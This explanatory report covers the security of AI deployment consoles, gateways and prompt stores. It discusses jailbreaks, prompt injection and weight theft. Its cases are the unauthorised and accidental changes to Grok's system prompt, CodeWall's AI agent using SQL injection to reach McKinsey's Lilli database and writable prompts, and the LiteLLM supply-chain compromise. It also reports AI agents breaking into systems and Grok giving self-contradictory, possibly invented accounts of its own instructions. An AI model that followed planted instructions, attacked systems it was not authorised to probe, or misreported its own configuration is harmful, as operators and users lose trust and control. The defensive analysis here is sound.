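# Security of the consoles and tools used to deploy and manage AI models

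## How a deployed AI model is run, and who can change it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and office assistants, runs inside ordinary software. An organisation that deploys one has to write and store its instructions, route questions to it, issue passwords, start it on a group of machines and switch it off for repairs. Staff do this through management consoles, which here means any graphical or programmatic interface used to configure, deploy, monitor or stop a model. Someone who gets into a console can use the model, redirect it, replace it or shut it down without knowing how it works internally.

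Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a deployed model as one software component among sensors, databases and other programs. Following earlier research, they judge that if an attacker already has access to the system, ordinary cyber attacks on its AI part are often more practical than the mathematical attacks on models that academics study. The risk therefore depends partly on who has access to each part of the system.

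### One request, from question to reply

A clerk at an insurance company might ask the claims staff's AI assistant whether a policy covers a burst pipe. The question goes first to the application, a chat window that the company's developers wrote and can change by publishing new code.

Before sending the question on, the application adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users usually do not see. For example, the operator might instruct the model to discuss only the company's policies and never to promise a payment. The application may also attach the text of the policy and a list of tools the model may call, such as a search of past claims. The system prompt is plain text in a code file, a settings file or a database, and anyone who can write to that place can change what the assistant does for every clerk.

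The next component is the gateway, a program between applications and models that forwards requests and holds the access keys. LiteLLM, for example, gives a company's applications a single address for more than 100 model providers. It also filters and logs requests and replies, and passes on calls to tools. Each user, team or project gets a key with its own budget and list of permitted models. This key is a credential, which is any password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request.

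Administrators manage the gateway in a browser, and their powers depend on their role. Under LiteLLM's *Role-based Access Controls (RBAC)*, a "proxy admin" controls every team, user and key, a viewer can see all of them but change nothing, and an ordinary user can create and delete only their own keys. A master key ranks above all these roles. LiteLLM's *Production rollout* guide tells operators to keep it in a separate secrets store and never give it to applications.

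The gateway passes the request to a serving cluster, the group of machines that runs the model. Some clusters run on Kubernetes, a system that assigns programs to machines. According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, a central set of components makes cluster-wide decisions, such as what runs where, and responds to changes. Cluster administrators normally have access to these components. On the machines, a serving engine loads the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and computes the reply.

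The weights come from a model registry, from which staff deploy approved versions of a model. *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's account of attacks that IBM's security testers carried out for clients, distinguishes the registry, which tracks versions, from the storage that holds the model files. Data scientists and engineers often have access to both. Other operators are stricter. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a service that runs language models on supercomputing infrastructure and lets only its administrators open the repository of model files and deployment settings.

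If the model's output calls for a search of past claims, the application runs the search with whatever permissions the developers gave it and sends the result back to the model. The finished reply then returns through the gateway to the clerk's screen.

Few companies run this whole chain themselves. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides it between a provider, who runs the model, the engine and the interface that receives requests, and a developer, who assembles the system prompt and the rest of the input. In finance, healthcare and government, the weights often run in an environment the customer controls or audits. Elsewhere, a developer may reach the provider through a reseller, and then has to trust the reseller's claim about which model answers.

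### Five kinds of control

Engineers distinguish the part of a system that handles users' requests from the control plane, which controls how the system is configured and run. Choosing a model version or issuing a key, for example, is done through the control plane. Gateways do both jobs. In *LLMoxie* (2026), a description of an AI system for writing scientific software, the gateway layer is the control plane because it enforces the access rules, but every request to a model also passes through it, so an intruder there can reach both the settings and the conversations.

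The table sets out five kinds of control that a person can gain over a model in service.

| Kind of control | Access it needs | How long the effect lasts | What a user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model | A working key, or a server that asks for none | Until the owner cancels the key or closes the server | Usually nothing; slow replies or refusals if the intruder uses up the budget |
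| Changing its instructions | Permission to write where the system prompt is kept | Until someone restores the old text | Odd answers after a crude change, perhaps nothing after a subtle one |
| Intercepting its traffic | Control of the gateway or of the network path | As long as the intruder stays, though the copies remain afterwards | Nothing, unless the intruder also alters the replies |
| Replacing the model | Permission to write to the stored model files, or to load new weights into the engine | Through restarts if the stored files changed; otherwise until the engine reloads the originals | Perhaps a change in tone or quality, which single replies rarely reveal |
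| Stopping it | A function that pauses the service or shuts it down | Until staff restart the service and shut the intruder out | The assistant stops answering |

The *Security* guide for vLLM, an engine for serving AI models, lists functions that do not require the key protecting ordinary requests. Anyone who can reach the server can use some of them to run the model, others to pause it or cancel work in progress, and another, intended for training, to update its weights. An operator who has set a key may well think it protects these functions too. The developers expect operators to restrict access to them with a private network or a filter in front of the server.

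Hawkins shows that replacing a model can require few permissions. On SageMaker, Amazon's platform for building and hosting models, his method needs write access to the file storage but only read access to the platform itself. Copying a model out requires read access to both. In his demonstration, the altered file also runs the attacker's code when the platform deploys it, so replacing a model can lead to control of the machine that runs it.

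An attacker can also change a model's instructions indirectly, by compromising the orchestration, the logic that orders tasks and routes data to and from the model. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes how such an attacker can insert tasks, loosen limits on the output or force the use of an unsafe tool, without having access to the model or editing the system prompt.

Replacement is the hardest of the five for a customer to detect, and Zhou and colleagues give a definition that makes the difficulty plain. Let M be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers. For every request x in the customer's workload, faithful service requires

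D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M(x) stand for the whole range of replies each could give, with their probabilities, D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless differences between machines. A single reply is one draw from that range. A customer who sees only single replies therefore cannot tell whether the condition holds.

Repeated sampling works better. Zhou and colleagues describe a test by Gao and colleagues that compares a service's replies with those from the published weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (the chance of detecting a real distortion) was 77.4% across a range of distortions. In a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services running Meta's Llama models differed from Meta's weights. Such a difference may come from compression to save money and is not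 necessarily the work of an intruder. If a developer keeps a model's weights secret, the test can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones.

### Who might take control

An outsider has no legitimate access, but may not need any. *InferD* (2026) cites a study of 320,102 language-model services reachable from the public internet, many of which required no login. The paper attributes this more to design than to carelessness, because makers of serving software assume a trusted network and leave the operator to supply one. Where there is a login, Hawkins finds that attackers commonly get credentials from shared folders, internal wikis, staff computers, public code sites and old data leaks, or by deceiving employees. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) similarly notes that settings files a company accidentally puts online can reveal the addresses of its model providers and the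 keys to them. An outsider can also be an AI system. TechCentral.ie reported that AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Insiders are employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access, as xAI employees did when they changed the instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok. They can alter any file their job lets them open. In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of threats to systems built on language models, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) find this risk both on a company's own premises and in a rented cloud. They consider it greater in the cloud because the customer neither knows nor controls who at the cloud company can reach the model.

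A vendor is an outside company that builds, hosts or manages the model or its tooling for the organisation that uses it. A vendor that runs the service sees every prompt and reply, and Zhou and colleagues consider how a dishonest one could read customers' data, substitute a cheaper model or overstate the bill. Attackers can also reach an organisation through an honest vendor. In a supply-chain attack, they tamper with software or services that the target trusts, and a company that installs a gateway or downloads a model has to trust many of these.

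Access controls can't block a harmful change ordered by the owner, because they check whether a person is authorized to make a change, and the owner is. The credentials are valid, and the log records an approved update. Any obstacle has to come from outside these controls, such as a contract, the law or staff who refuse.

### The parts under a standard threat model

Security engineers often check systems against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Moia and colleagues adapt STRIDE to language models and score each threat from 0 to 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale. Their scenario of an application whose model is in the cloud resembles the insurance company's assistant.

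Spoofing means posing as someone else. An attacker with a clerk's stolen key can use the model (6.4), while one who impersonates the cloud server can read and alter the traffic (5.1). Moia and colleagues define tampering to include changes to settings files and access permissions as well as data, so it covers rewriting a system prompt as well as replacing a model. They score tampering by an insider at 6.3.

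Repudiation covers people who act without leaving a usable trace, because the system keeps poor logs or none. It does not give anyone control, but it makes other kinds of control last longer, since an owner who cannot see a change will not reverse it. The review defines information disclosure as an attacker extracting secrets from the model by querying it or taking it apart. This definition is too narrow for a console, because someone who controls the gateway can read conversations without querying the model. The review covers this danger under spoofed servers and insiders.

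Denial of service usually means flooding a system until it fails, and the review scores a forced crash at 5.3. Someone with access to the console can instead pause the model. Elevation of privilege means going from limited permissions to broader ones, as when an intruder with a clerk's account exploits a software flaw to become an administrator (6.6). It can lead to all five kinds of control.

The scores do not help much in deciding what to fix first, because they range only from 4.6 to 7.1 across the whole scenario. Moia and colleagues also concede that the method cannot account for the extra insider risk in a rented cloud. The owner with full authority does not fit well under any of the six headings, because a change the owner orders looks like tampering but the owner has the right to make it.

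### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and stolen weights

Research on the security of hosted models has focused on attacks made through the ordinary input. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2% dealt with whether a model follows its rules. They included only a representative sample of the studies on that topic, so its true share is probably higher.

In jailbreaking, the best-known attack through a model's input, a user words a request so that the model produces something its safeguards should have prevented. In prompt injection, a model reads a document or other material and treats text in it as an instruction. For example, a claimant might hide a line in a letter that tells the assistant to recommend payment, and the clerk who uploads the letter would not see it. Zhou and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for users who override the developer's instructions directly.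 These attacks are possible because the model receives the system prompt, the clerk's question and the claimant's letter as one run of text, and nothing in current models enforces a boundary between them.

Both attacks depend on how the model responds to particular words, and they can fail. They usually affect only the conversations in which those words appear. A person who edits the system prompt through a console does not need to persuade the model to bypass a safeguard, and the new text applies to every clerk from the next conversation on. However, if the assistant has a tool that can change settings, a successful injection may reach the console through the model.

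According to Hawkins, a thief who copies a model's weights can use them to build a rival product, search for inputs that fool the model, extract embedded passwords, or add hidden behaviour and pass the altered model on to others. Red Hat, a software company, adds that an attacker can probe a cloned model offline, where the owner can't monitor or limit its use. Some weights can be stolen without access to a console. Zhou and colleagues recount how researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI's production models through the public interface for less than $20, after which providers restricted the features that had made this possible.

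The original model meanwhile keeps answering the clerk under its owner's instructions, and the thief cannot read its conversations or change its replies. Console access gives an intruder control over the model people are using, but much of that control ends when the owner cancels the credential, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy. An intruder may want both a copy and control. In Hawkins's demonstration, he downloaded the model, altered the copy and uploaded it in place of the original.

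## xAI's Grok: employees who changed the instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. People can use it as an ordinary chat assistant, but it also replies in public on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it in a post. xAI says that twice in 2025 someone changed Grok's system prompt without approval. In both cases, permission to edit the prompt was enough.

### February 2025: sources to ignore

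In February, users of the new Grok 3 found a line in its instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the discovery to screenshots from an X user called Wyatt Walls. The line also appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning, the intermediate text users can choose to see before an answer. The instruction did not work very well, and in an exchange The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) described, Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

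According to The Decoder (2025), the line was part of Grok's search instructions. It therefore affected which evidence Grok used but did not dictate an opinion. Someone who asked about misinformation on X could have received a normal-looking answer with some sources missing.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the change on 23 February. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had made it believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, but it is unclear how long it had been there.

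Babuschkin didn't describe any safeguard the employee had to bypass. He wrote that he wished the employee had talked to him first, which suggests that one person could deploy new instructions alone, and that consulting a colleague was customary but not required by the software.

He also said that xAI deliberately left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company asked Grok to do. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced that post from a screenshot in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, because the post was no longer on X by July.

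### May 2025: an answer to every question

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat printed. The company called it an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X and said it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Grok brought up "white genocide", the claim that violence against white farmers in South Africa amounts to genocide, in reply to posts about other things. A user who asked about a baseball player's salary also got a discussion of the song "Kill the Boer". Renée DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes a similar lecture under a video of a kitten playing with water.

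Users and journalists noticed the behaviour before xAI commented on it. The Decoder credits Aric Toler of the *New York Times* with first documenting it, and CNBC's reporters reproduced it from several accounts. It stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many of the replies were deleted. The altered prompt may have been live for longer than a few hours, because CNBC reported that users noticed the odd answers on Wednesday afternoon, which even on the US east coast began nearly six hours after the time xAI gave for the change.

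This time xAI had a safeguard, a code review process in which someone else examines a change before it goes into service, but the company said it "was circumvented". xAI did not say how this happened, though an employee might, for example, use an emergency override or edit the live text directly. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that the company also did not explain how an unauthorised person had such access or why nobody had noticed at first.

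The unnamed person made a crude change, but the same access would have allowed a much less visible one, such as a slight slant in Grok's replies about a company or a candidate. Permission to edit the prompt would not by itself have let the person copy the weights or read users' private conversations, but xAI did not say what other permissions they had.

### Doubts about the lone employee

The account of an employee acting alone comes from xAI, and it is less definite for May than for February. The company did not identify anyone in May, and WSVN reported that the phrase "rogue employee" came from one of Grok's replies. xAI implied that an insider was responsible mainly by promising to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

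DiResta noted that this was the second time the public had heard of a lone insider, and that it was still unclear who had made the change. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* asked why one company had so many of these incidents, and pointed to its owner's interest in South African politics. Platformer wrote that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans and posted several more the day after the incident.

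These are reasons for suspicion, but they do not show that Musk or any other manager ordered the change. If a manager with the authority to approve the new text had asked for it, the change would still have broken xAI's stated policies, but it would not have been the act of a rogue insider, and stricter checks on employees would have been the wrong remedy.

### Could Grok report its own instructions?

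Many people tried to find out what had happened by asking Grok. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) quoted a reply to the question "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported another reply that blamed the company directly. Grok also produced the supposed text of the instruction, which required it to accept the narrative as real and to reflect this in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

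That wording would explain the baseball replies, and xAI later confirmed in general terms that someone had changed the prompt. But Grok's explanations are weak evidence on their own. In the ones CNBC saw, Grok concluded that a deliberate adjustment was likely by citing X posts and news reports about the strange behaviour, so it was at least partly repeating what people were already saying about it. CNBC's question was also leading.

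By the next morning, Grok was giving the opposite answer. It replied to CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. The Present Age (2025) quoted a later reply that gave "an over-weighted subset of training data" as the cause, which contradicts xAI's explanation. Platformer warned readers not to trust Grok's version of the prompt because chatbots make things up.

The February evidence was better, because the instruction appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning and Babuschkin then confirmed it. A system prompt is difficult to hide completely from users, since the model may repeat it even when instructed to keep it secret.

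In May, though, people could tell something was wrong without seeing the prompt, because the instruction affected so many unrelated conversations that thousands of readers could compare the results in public. According to Platformer, this broad effect led two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media for *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) to suspect the system prompt, which someone would edit to change a chatbot's output very quickly, with no regard for the effect on everything else.

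Slower methods can be harder to spot. AI Futures Project argues that a company with a long-term plan to influence opinion could build in the bias through fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the weights) without changing the prompt. A careful author could also limit a prompt instruction to questions where a slanted answer would seem natural. The February instruction came closer to this, and users caught it largely because xAI had left the prompt visible to them.

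### July 2025: changes the company made itself

After the May incident, xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps a dated history of changes, and invite comments on each change to them. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

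Grok failed publicly again less than eight weeks later, and this time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) recounted that in June Musk had announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users for "divisive facts". Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to its published instructions telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By 8 July Grok was posting antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the line that day.

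xAI's own explanation, which followed on 12 July, was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, to code upstream of the bot, had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

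To find the cause, xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions and checked how the output changed, a method called ablation. In its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the company singled out three passages. One told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused, so it produced more hate speech in threads that were already full of it.

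There are several problems with this account:

- Axios quotes a post of 5 July in which Grok repeated an antisemitic trope about Jewish people running Hollywood studios. This was two days before the update.
- Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) printed this remark alongside xAI's statement, and the two are hard to reconcile if the model had no part in the problem.
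- The historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into the posts "easily falsified", in a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, gave NPR an explanation that allows for both causes. He said developers initially train these models on unfiltered online text, and the new instructions appeared to encourage Grok to reproduce the toxic parts of it. This seems more plausible than blaming the old instructions alone, though it does not show how much each set contributed.

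The July changes show why it helps to separate whether a change was approved from whether its effects were bad. A change is unauthorised if nobody with the proper authority approved it, even if it improves the answers. xAI said the February and May changes were unauthorised. In July, the company deliberately published one new instruction and said a software update had accidentally restored others. Nobody at xAI claimed that an employee had exceeded their authority, but the results were at least as bad as in May.

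A review that employees cannot bypass addresses the first problem but helps much less with the second, because the reviewers may want the change or fail to foresee its effects. For that, a company has to test new instructions before release, including on hostile threads like those Grok replies to on X. If xAI's explanation is right, it also has to test ordinary code updates, since this one changed Grok's instructions though nobody meant to edit the prompt.

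### What became of the promises

The July incident also showed that the prompts xAI published could differ from the ones in use, because the company was copying them to GitHub by hand. Willison searched the published prompts' history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never been there. He urged xAI to automate the process.

xAI did publish its next correction. In mid-July Grok 4 was searching for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion, and a search for its surname had turned up the "MechaHitler" meme. The company adjusted the prompts and posted the details on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, at a time when it found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

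The updates then appear to have stopped. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompts were last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated several other projects in August or September 2026. Around April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products. xAI released the code of its programming tool, Grok Build, in 2026, including that tool's prompt, but this is a separate product. It would be surprising if Grok's chat prompts had stayed the same for ten months, given that xAI changed them several times in July 2025 alone.

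Even a company that keeps publishing its system prompts may not reveal every instruction its model receives. AI Futures Project notes that some people suggested the May instruction reached Grok through a peripheral tool rather than the system prompt. If so, a public prompt would not have revealed it. A company could also publish one prompt and use another. The project expects whistleblower protections and laws against corporate deception to discourage this.

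Outsiders cannot easily check the other two promises, review and monitoring, because both take place inside the company. The July incident gives some evidence about monitoring. xAI said it observed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but it did not disable the bot until about 3:13 that afternoon. The July changes do not show whether a single employee could still get around review.

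## McKinsey's Lilli: instructions kept in a database that outsiders could write to

An employee's permissions were enough to change Grok's instructions, but an outsider may have been able to change those of Lilli, an internal AI assistant at the consulting firm McKinsey, without logging in. Lilli went into service in 2023. Consultants use it to analyse documents and search the firm's research, and the firm's roughly 43,000 employees send it more than 500,000 requests a month.

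On 28 February 2026, a security startup called CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli, giving it a domain name but no password. (An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself.) CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, claims that within two hours the agent could read and write to the entire database behind the live service. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing. He had asked a model to suggest well-known organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws, and it picked McKinsey.

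### How the agent got in

Lilli's servers receive requests through many separate interfaces, each for a particular task. According to CodeWall, McKinsey had left the documentation for more than 200 of them open to the public, and 22 did not require a login. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database.

A search request contains field names, such as "topic" or "date", and a value for each field. To save the request, the server built a database command from both. McKinsey's developers had protected the values by having the server send them separately, so the database would treat them only as data. But the server copied the field names directly into the command, so anyone who sent a request could add instructions to the command by putting them in a field name. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use, and has been known since the 1990s.

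The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent. Over fifteen attempts, it used the errors to work out how the command was built, until the database began to return real data. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners missed the flaw, as did a widely used free scanner that CodeWall tried. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), finds this plausible because most testing tools concentrate on values rather than field names. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, adds that the standard protection for values doesn't work for names, which developers have to check in some other way.

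The agent also found that a server would return an employee's records without checking who was asking. CodeWall says it combined the two flaws to read individual employees' search histories.

D'Angelo and Kiledjian both describe the case, which did not involve tricking the model, as an ordinary software failure whose consequences were unusual because of what the database held.

### Instructions stored as data

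CodeWall says the agent reached 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the research library that Lilli searches. Stealing this data could do McKinsey and its clients great harm, but it would not change what Lilli told its users. CodeWall says the same database also held Lilli's system prompts, and that an intruder could have rewritten them with a single command. Lilli would then have followed the new text in later conversations.

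Storing prompts in a database, rather than in the program's code, lets an expert correct a sentence without waiting for an engineer to release a new version of the program. Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts* describes a common setup in which staff edit prompts on a web page and the application fetches the current text while it runs. Each save creates a new version, and a label marks the one in use. When someone moves the label, running applications pick up the new text about a minute later. PostHog's *Prompt management* describes a similar product.

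The convenience comes from skipping the software release, which is also where a second person would normally review a change. At xAI, whoever altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 had to get around a code review, but an edit made directly in Lilli's database would not have gone through one. Prompt stores can have their own safeguards. Langfuse lets a company restrict who may move the label and logs each action, though as of September 2026 both features require certain paid plans or an enterprise licence. An intruder who writes to the underlying database might bypass these controls. To detect such edits, a company could regularly compare the live prompts with a copy kept elsewhere, or have the application check a digital signature before using them.

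An edited system prompt can affect every later conversation. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) notes that the attacker does not need to know what users will ask. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant rates the mood of sentences from 0 to 1, and a line added to its prompt lowers every score by 0.3.

It is unclear how much a single edit to Lilli's prompts would have changed. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that 95 system prompts were writable, a number that others have repeated. CodeWall instead describes "95 configs across 12 model types", which it lists among the things the agent found beyond the database. It does not say how many contained prompts, or how many of those an intruder could have edited. McKinsey has described a layer in Lilli that sends requests to different models depending on the task, so a change to one prompt might have affected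 only some of the answers. But one database command can change many entries at once.

MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques includes *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, which covers changes to an agent's system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings. An attacker can use these changes to leak data through hidden instructions or to remove the need for human approval. Similarly, CodeWall says new instructions might have skewed Lilli's financial analysis or made it include confidential details in text that consultants would then paste into documents for clients.

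Rewriting a prompt, however, removes only the restrictions that the prompt imposed. If the server itself checks which files an employee may open, new instructions to the model do not change that access. D'Angelo points out that the danger is greater when the same database also holds the access permissions and the rules for what the assistant retrieves.

### A one-digit edit

Suppose analysts at a bank use an assistant to estimate what companies are worth. Its system prompt includes the line "If the analyst gives no long-term growth rate, assume 2%," and an intruder changes the 2 to a 3.

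A common formula for the value of a company is

V = C / (r − g)

where C is next year's cash flow, r is the annual return that investors require and g is the long-term growth rate. For a company with a cash flow of €10 million and a required return of 9%, the original prompt gives 10 / (0.09 − 0.02), or about €143 million. The altered prompt gives 10 / (0.09 − 0.03), or about €167 million, which is 17% more.

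The answer would look normal because the arithmetic would be correct and 3% is not an absurd assumption. The assistant might even state it openly. Analysts who supply their own growth rate would get the same result as before, so the error would appear in only some valuations.

An analyst who knows that the bank normally assumes 2% could notice on the first day, but only if they read the assumptions as well as the total. A senior colleague might notice weeks later, when comparing the new figure with an older valuation of the same company. A client who bought the company at the inflated price might find out after a year or more, and would probably blame the market.

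The people who run the assistant are better placed to catch the edit early. If they ask it the same test question every night and know the correct answer, they would see the change the next morning. An alert for changes to the prompt could reach them within minutes. CodeWall claims that an altered prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute because some companies log changes to their databases, but a log helps only if someone checks it.

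Two experiments suggest that ordinary users can't be relied on to notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with the help of a chatbot instructed to steer them towards sponsored titles. Only 17.9% detected the persuasion, and only 9.5% did when the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested assistants that manipulated people over financial decisions. Depending on the version of the assistant, 13.2% or 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of a hidden motive, while most rated the assistant as helpful. The researchers did not ask directly about motives, so more people may have been suspicious.

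Professional analysts check figures more carefully than someone choosing a book, but the altered growth rate involves no persuasion that might make them suspicious, unlike the conversations in these experiments. The analysts would also be working in separate private chats, so they would be less able to compare answers than the thousands of people who could see Grok's strange replies in public.

### What CodeWall demonstrated

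CodeWall does not report changing any prompt, and nobody else has reported finding an altered one. The table compares CodeWall's main claims with the evidence it published and the response from McKinsey's side.

| Claim | Evidence CodeWall published | Response from McKinsey's side |
|---|---|---|
| Lilli had a serious flaw | A description of the steps, without the commands or screenshots | Confirmed the flaw and said it fixed it within hours |
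| An outsider could reach 46.5 million messages | A total, with no sign of how many the agent read | Found no evidence that anyone without authorisation accessed client data |
| An outsider could reach 728,000 files | A total, and a statement that the database held the file names and download addresses | A person close to the firm said the files were stored elsewhere and "never at risk" |
| An outsider could rewrite the system prompts | A statement that the flaw allowed writing as well as reading | No comment on the prompts in its public statement |

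The remark about the files comes from the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. The rest of the right-hand column is based on McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which the firm issued on 11 March after an investigation with an outside forensics company.

Kiledjian accepts that the flaw was probably real and serious, and he takes McKinsey's response as support. His main complaint is that CodeWall did not distinguish data an intruder could have reached from data the agent opened or copied. The totals might be counts of database entries, which a program can obtain without reading any of them. He also doubts the two-hour figure, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly. The detailed error messages may have sped up the extraction, but CodeWall did not publish enough for anyone to check.

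The claim that outsiders could write to the prompts is plausible but unproven. The flawed interface saved searches, so it must have had permission to write to part of the database. But administrators can limit that permission to particular tables, and CodeWall published nothing to show that it extended to the prompts. Even the safest test, changing a harmless prompt and then restoring it, would have altered a live system that thousands of people were using.

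McKinsey's denial is also limited to client data and clients' confidential information. It does not mention employees' search histories, which CodeWall says the agent read. McKinsey could be right that client data was untouched even if CodeWall is right about the histories.

CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic because it sells this kind of testing and was looking for customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter* notes that all the details of CodeWall's next published test, on the recruiting platform Jack & Jill, came from the company. The evidence on Lilli is better because McKinsey confirmed that there was a vulnerability. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had corrected the post before publication and agreed on the date. If so, they had a chance to remove plain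 errors, but they didn't necessarily endorse every number.

Price and Kiledjian also disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. Price argues that McKinsey's public disclosure policy explicitly authorised tests within its guidelines. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not automatically allow someone to explore a live database, and that neither CodeWall nor the press had confirmed that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli. He also thinks that nine days between discovery and publication left too little time to find out whether someone else had used the flaw first.

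CodeWall says it reported the flaw on 1 March and that McKinsey closed the open interfaces the next day. That stopped further access through them but would not have undone any earlier edit to a prompt. Wharton recommends that after an incident like this, companies ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its past answers. An intruder could have changed a prompt for a month and then restored the original, so inspecting the current prompts would not be enough. McKinsey would need a reliable history of the prompts to rule this out, and it has not said publicly whether it has one.

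## LiteLLM: a compromised gateway between applications and models

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use, and waited for them to install it, rather than attacking one company's assistant directly as CodeWall did. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day, though automated systems account for many of these.

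### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Suppose a company has ten applications that each use models from five providers. Without a gateway, its developers might have to store five provider keys in every application, which makes 50 copies to protect and replace. A gateway keeps the five provider keys in one place, and each application needs only an internal key. Administrators can cancel one application's access without disturbing the others. However, anyone who can read the gateway's settings or memory can take all five provider keys.

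A gateway often has access to other credentials too, such as database passwords in the settings of the machine it runs on. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Sonatype, who said an attacker with this access can steal secrets without breaking into the systems those secrets protect.

Many programs also include LiteLLM as a component without running a gateway. Popular toolkits for building AI agents, such as CrewAI, install it automatically, so a company can have LiteLLM on its developers' laptops without anyone choosing to install it.

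### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many developers run it in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test new code and package it for release. A scanner needs to read much of the data on the build machine, often including credentials.

In late February, an intruder exploited a misconfigured task in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, while Trend Micro names a user called MegaGame10418. Aqua began replacing its credentials around 1 March but took a few days and did not cancel the old ones all at once. The company later said the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the replacements.

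On 19 March, TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy add-on to malicious code. Developers who requested a version they had used for months received the malicious code instead. It stole credentials from the build machine and then ran the real scan, so the output looked normal.

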